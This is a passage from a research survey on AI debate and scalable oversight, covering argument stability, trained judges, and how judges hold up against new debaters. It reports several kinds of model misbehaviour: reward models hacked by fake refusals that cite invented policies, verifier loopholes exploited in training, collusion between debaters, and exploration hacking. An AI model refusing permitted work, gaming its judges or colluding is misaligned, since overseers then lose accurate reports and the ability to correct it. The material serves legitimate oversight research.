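for some small number $\rho$. When all ten modules have to work, $\rho$ is 10, because errors of ten points are enough to overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. Bob would have to lower his probability for every favourable study by 25 points to overturn that claim, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. An error in the definition of stability invalidated the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and the 2026 version corrects it.

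*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a successor with simpler rules, in which Bob may either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to dispute. If Alice claims that two thirds of the studies are favourable when fewer than half are, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her if he picks one of the studies she counts as favourable at random. If she claims 50 favourable studies out of 99, one mistake would reverse the result, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

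For an argument with $d$ levels, the number of debates needed to reliably catch a lie grows roughly as $\rho^d$. With 99 studies at each of three levels and $\rho=4$, this is on the order of $4^3=64$ debates, compared with $99^3=970{,}299$ individual claims to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

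### Clear arguments and stable ones

In the mathematics problems, stability and legibility seem to conflict. A legible solution is usually a single chain of steps that must all be right. With ten steps, $\rho$ is 10, the worst possible value, and a debate has no advantage over checking each step. Writing the chain more clearly doesn't change $\rho$.

An argument is more stable when it has independent support, such as a second method that reaches the same answer or tests that overlap. Kirchner and colleagues' prover did something like this when it was trained only for correctness. It began solving each problem in several ways, but its solutions were too long for people to judge in 45 seconds. Kim and Lee's translator did the opposite and deleted a step. A developer who wanted arguments to be both stable and legible would need to reward translators for adding independent checks as well as for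 convincing a small verifier.

For chains that can't be made stable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and debate only the subclaims that depend on uncertain evidence.

Legible writing could still help a prover–estimator debate, though more modestly. For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend having both models read an argument step by step and estimate whether each claim is true. A solution with one claim per line suits this. The estimator could then express doubt about a line without proving it wrong, whereas an ordinary critic must either invent an error or concede.

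### The missing comparison

Research on the two stages has mostly proceeded separately. Elasky and colleagues describe prover–verifier games as complementary to debate, since they involve a single agent and aim at legible reasoning instead of true conclusions. Their own debates used solutions from models without checkability training. Testing the stacked design would take at least four conditions:

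| | Judge reads the solution alone | Judge also reads a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Original solution | Neither treatment | Debate only |
| Legible solution | Legibility only | Both |

Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time with neither method, 78% with legibility training only and 80% with debate only. If the two gains added up, the judge would be right 88% of the time with both. A result of 81% would suggest that the two methods help with mostly the same errors, and a developer could choose the cheaper one. A result above 88% would support the main argument for combining them, that critics are more useful when errors are easy to point to.

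The legible solutions should come from a translator, because ordinary checkability training also changes which answers the model gets right. With a translator, all four conditions can use the same answers, so any difference comes from the writing. A fifth condition with an untrained translator would show whether the training matters or any rewriting would do. The judge should also be a different model from the verifier used to train the translator. Otherwise, a higher acceptance rate might only mean that the translator had learned that verifier's weaknesses.

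The critic needs separate training on legible and less legible solutions, since a critic trained only on the less legible ones might do badly on the others. Limiting the critic to 50 words in some debates and 150 in others would test whether legible solutions allow shorter objections. If they do, the 50-word limit should reduce the judge's accuracy less for legible solutions than for less legible ones.

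Current models solve grade-school mathematics almost perfectly, so the test needs harder problems on which they still make mistakes of their own. It should include deliberately sneaky solutions as a separate group. It should also include some obfuscated arguments, for which the theory predicts that legibility will help little or not at all.

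## Does a trained judge hold up against new debaters, new questions and strong optimisation?

A developer can train a judge only on questions with known answers, but needs its verdicts on questions without them. By the time the judge is used on those questions, the debaters will be newer and stronger, and they may have found its weaknesses over thousands of training steps. Good accuracy on the original questions doesn't guarantee that the judge will stay accurate when the questions change, the debaters improve, or the debaters are trained against it.

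### Training on some tasks, judging another

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan proposed a way to find out. The researchers know the answers to every task in this test, but keep those for the last task out of training:

1. Collect several tasks with reliable answers, such as questions with a definite solution or a large set of expert labels.
2. Train a debater on these tasks, and train the judge alongside it on the known answers.
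3. Check that both improve on held-out questions from the same tasks.
4. Freeze the judge and choose a task that it has never seen.
5. Train a debater on the new task, using only the frozen judge's verdicts as rewards. This debater should probably not share weights with the earlier one.
6. Use the new task's answers to measure the judge's accuracy as the debater improves.

For example, a judge might learn from debates about stories and mathematics, and then hear Alice and Bob argue about the program that mishandles repeated values. Suppose that an untrained judge is right about 70% of such programs, the frozen judge about 76%, and a judge trained on labelled programs about 80%. Training on the other tasks would then provide

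$$\frac{76-70}{80-70}=60\%$$

of the benefit of training on labelled programs. The trend matters at least as much as this figure. If the frozen judge started at 76% and fell to 65% as the new debater trained, its skill would have transferred but would not have survived optimisation.

Nobody appears to have published the full test. Radhakrishnan saw the shortage of suitable tasks as the main obstacle. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* comes closest. Arnesen, Rein and Michael held a trained judge fixed while they trained new debaters against it. The judge remained useful, but it was still judging the same kind of reading question.

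There is some reason to expect a judge's training to carry over to new debaters and questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) suggests that judging a debate carefully is an unfamiliar task for language models, and recommends fine-tuning them on it. Training should help with any subject if it teaches the judge to work through the disputed step and ignore bold type, but it will be useless against a new debater if it mostly teaches the judge how one debater tends to phrase its lies.

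### Newer answers and unseen questions

Studies of judges that don't read debates give some idea of how quickly a judge's training goes out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. The questions were olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR data set and multiple-choice questions in 14 fields from MMLU-Pro. Four older, weaker models wrote one set of answers, and five stronger, mostly newer models wrote the other. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt, and the stronger models solved 42% to 50%.

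The judges were three base models, each trained in three ways: imitating a teacher model's correct judgements, learning to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones, and a combination of the two. The table shows the second method's results on mathematics, calculated from the published differences. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a judge trained and tested on older answers.

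| Base model | Trained on older, judging newer | Trained on newer, judging newer | Trained on newer, judging older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | +1.2 | −2.3 |

In all nine combinations of base model and method, judges trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer answers than on older ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because the judges in the table that trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The results for MMLU-Pro followed the same pattern.

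Unseen questions were a larger problem. In 17 of 18 comparisons on mathematics, judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points. A judge may have learned the answers to its training questions, which would help it assess new solutions to them. The new questions came from the same collection as the old ones, so this change was much smaller than moving from stories to programs.

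None of these judges read a debate. A judge of debates would probably go out of date in a similar way, because new debaters make new kinds of mistake. A critic could reduce the effect by pointing out errors that the judge has never seen. But debaters train against the judge, and the models that wrote these answers did not, so the effect could also be larger in debate.

### Models that learn to satisfy a judge

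Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did train models against their judges, though again without debates. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and used its scores from 0 to 9 to train smaller judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. They then trained three small language models on everyday requests, using the smaller judges' scores as rewards, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

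Agreement is a measure of how closely each judge matched the gold standard on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold standard's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking guides | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | High |
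| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on the test set did not predict which judges would hold up during training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with marking guides had the highest agreement but failed, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement appeared to succeed. Radhakrishnan's 77.7% accuracy and ScamCourt's 93.4% are also results on fixed test sets, so they are weak evidence of how those judges would fare under prolonged optimisation.

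The high scores also came from judge hacking. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model refused, claiming a platform policy forbade the task. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy against exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy in more than 100 outputs that they inspected by hand. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge kept giving these outputs high scores. GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, preferred the same model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

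Researchers need answers known to be correct to run Radhakrishnan's test, because a stronger model checking the judge may be fooled by the same trick. However, an opponent could easily expose this trick by pointing out that nobody forbids essays about good habits. The generator in Kenton and colleagues' baseline also learned to write fake reviews of its own work, and adding a critic stopped it. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to give a trained judge a critic as well.

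### Why a new debater can find an old flaw

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compares a small model with a version fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Models learned to exploit the fine-tuned version in all three training runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

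Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Let $N$ be the number of attempts in a training step, $p$ the share that use the trick, and $f$ the judge's chance of accepting it. The expected number of rewarded tricks per step is

$$N\,p\,f,$$

which they call the trick's exposure. With 256 attempts, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.1. The researchers planted 14 tricks in the models' earlier training data at different rates. In the 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. It was the one that the judge accepted most often in only six.

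The tricks were too rare to spread unless they were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often models discover them naturally. The formula still suggests why a frozen judge might fail against a new debater. Suppose the judge always believes a certain bluff, but the debaters it trained with used it only once in a million arguments. The judge has probably never seen a labelled example of the bluff, so it has had no chance to learn to reject it. If a new debater uses the bluff once in a hundred arguments, the judge's exposure to it is 10,000 times as high.

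The model learned to use tricks only on hard problems. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so a rewarded attempt has more influence when most of the others fail. An accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on training on hard problems as on easy ones. Scalable oversight is mainly meant for hard problems, so tricks like these would have more influence there.

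### What retraining fixes and what it may break

A developer could respond to each new trick by labelling examples of it and retraining the judge. Radhakrishnan's debater stopped using a dishonest phrase it had often used once the judge was trained alongside it. In Singh and colleagues' study, further training on newer answers helped a judge that had been trained on older ones. Its disadvantage on newer answers, compared with a judge trained only on those, fell from 7.0 points to 3.3 for Llama, from 4.3 to zero for Ministral and from 4.4 to 0.7 for Mistral.

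However, fixing one flaw in the judge may only lead the model to exploit another. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the trick that had taken over before. A different trick then took over, only 10 training steps later than the first had in one run and 20 in the other.

Retraining might also make a judge forget how to spot old tricks. Singh and colleagues' published figures conflict on this. In one chart, two of the three retrained judges score 1 to 2 points below their original accuracy on older answers, while the other charts imply that all three improved. Mixing old examples with new ones, as Kirchner and colleagues did, guards against forgetting as long as the developer keeps enough of the old ones.

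If the judge does forget, training can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the judge learns to penalise long speeches, so debaters switch to short, confident bluffs. Once it learns to penalise those, and its recent data no longer contain long speeches, long speeches work again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by having each player face versions of its opponent from 5% of training earlier and later. The generator kept improving for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, and they found no clear cycles. But their judge was frozen, and comparing versions so close together could miss a slow cycle. A judge that learns adds a third changing strategy, so a developer should also test it against much older debaters.

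A judge may also learn to recognise the debaters' style instead of checking their claims. If dishonest debaters use more adjectives, a judge can score well by counting adjectives. Such a judge would do well against the debaters it trained with, even on new questions, but fail when the style changed. The classifier check that Kirchner and colleagues used on their provers would work for debates too. If a classifier that sees only word counts and punctuation can predict which debater is right, the judge probably can too.

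Blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters are harder to fix, because neither debater will raise the problem. Labels can correct the judge only on questions that have them, and the transfer problem concerns questions that don't. Several judges might help if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but no kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct initial belief more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panel was diverse, which is a reason to use models from different families.

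### A joint training run that taught almost nothing

Even with the right incentives, joint training may not teach the players much. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both players of a prover–estimator debate on QuALITY reading questions, starting from copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two larger models acted as the oracle and ruled on whether the subclaims were true. The estimator trained on these rulings every round, much as a trained judge learns from labels. The prover trained every fifth round and received a higher reward when it found subclaims that the estimator had misjudged.

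After 100 rounds, the estimator was right only about 60% of the time, with no clear upward trend. The prover had hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one transcript, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 0.5, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

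Guan and Hou conclude that debate's incentives are structurally mismatched with the way language models learn, but their results don't support so strong a conclusion. A prover that knows which subclaims are true can easily beat a probability of 0.5, so this prover had a chance to do better and never learned to use it. The models may well have been too small. Guan and Hou also mention noisy rulings from the oracle and very short debates, and they don't regard the experiment as a refutation of the protocol. Kenton and colleagues used far more capable models as debaters, and those clearly did learn.

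But the experiment illustrates a gap in the theory. A proof that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach that equilibrium. UK AISI identifies the same gap in its outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a debate-trained research assistant would be safe to use. It notes that efficient methods exist for solving some simple games in which one player commits first, but considers it quite uncertain whether ordinary training can do the same for debate.

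Guan and Hou suggest training more gradually. Researchers would first make the oracle's rulings reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then let both players learn, with the prover learning more slowly. For a judge of debates, this would mean supervised training on a fixed collection of debates before any joint training.

### Could the debaters collude?

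Two copies of one model might do better by protecting each other than by competing. Bob could keep quiet about the list 3, 8, 8 in return for Alice ignoring his mistakes in another debate. Zero-sum scoring discourages this because Bob loses reward by keeping quiet, so training should push him to speak up.

That argument fails if a model deliberately gives up reward. UK AISI is concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a certain kind of objection, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, the earlier training probably stopped short of the players' best strategies. UK AISI says there are no reliable methods yet for ruling out exploration hacking.

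The judge could also collude. UK AISI proposes using a model to simulate human judges, but warns that this model might deliberately misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the model being trained. It suggests using a judge too weak to deceive anyone, and confirming this with tests. High accuracy on labelled questions would not rule out deception, because a judge that could recognise those questions might answer them honestly and lie about the rest.

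### Is last year's model good enough?

Debate already takes a lot of compute, and training the judge adds more. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate needs more training steps and more complicated software than their baseline. If the generator and critic share weights, one role may interfere with the other, but separate weights double the memory needed. A judge that reasons also takes a lot of compute to run. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train a small model and another 32 to run its judge, for about 120 hours.

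A cheaper option is to use the previous generation of a model as the judge, without special training, and pair it with a critic from the new generation. Kenton and colleagues consider this a realistic way to develop AI. The judge needs no labels, and the critic improves along with the generator. Elasky and colleagues' results support this option, since a single critique was usually enough and Claude Opus 4.5 judged logic puzzles better with Opus 4.6 as critic.

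An older model used as the judge may have flaws, and critics trained against a frozen judge have learned to exploit such flaws unless the rules limited them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that only judges above a certain level of ability benefit from debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so a much larger gap in ability could cause different failures. A developer could fine-tune the older model on debates wherever labels exist and keep the original for comparison. If the trained version did no better than the original on a new task, the extra training would be hard to justify.

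### Should the models be opponents at all?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the problem lies in debate itself, because it requires one model to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can, and a weak judge may be unable to resist. In their alternative, two advisers try to find the truth together. At each turn, they identify the crux, the point their disagreement depends on, and each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the discussion.

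The researchers took 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, choosing only those where one adviser was right and the other wrong. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Their accuracy, averaged over the three sets, was:

| What the judge reads | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
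| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from each adviser | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set. Debate did very badly. Exactly one of the two advisers was right on each question, so choosing between them at random would have given 50%. But collaboration's average was also below the 64.6% the judge would have reached by always trusting the better adviser's first answer.

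The judge contributed almost nothing to the collaborative result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often one adviser persuaded the other of the right answer. In most of the remaining cases, the adviser with the right answer gave it up or both ended up wrong after switching, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge had no protection against this. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, collaboration was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about 3 points worse for stronger ones.

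Jiang and colleagues did not use the method for training, and they assumed that the advisers were honest. If both advisers earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they would have a reason to agree quickly on anything plausible and no reason to expose each other. Collaboration therefore looks most useful for getting answers from models that a developer already trusts, while debate is meant for models that might deceive the judge. The judges also had no training on debates, so the comparison doesn't show how much such training could improve debate's poor result.
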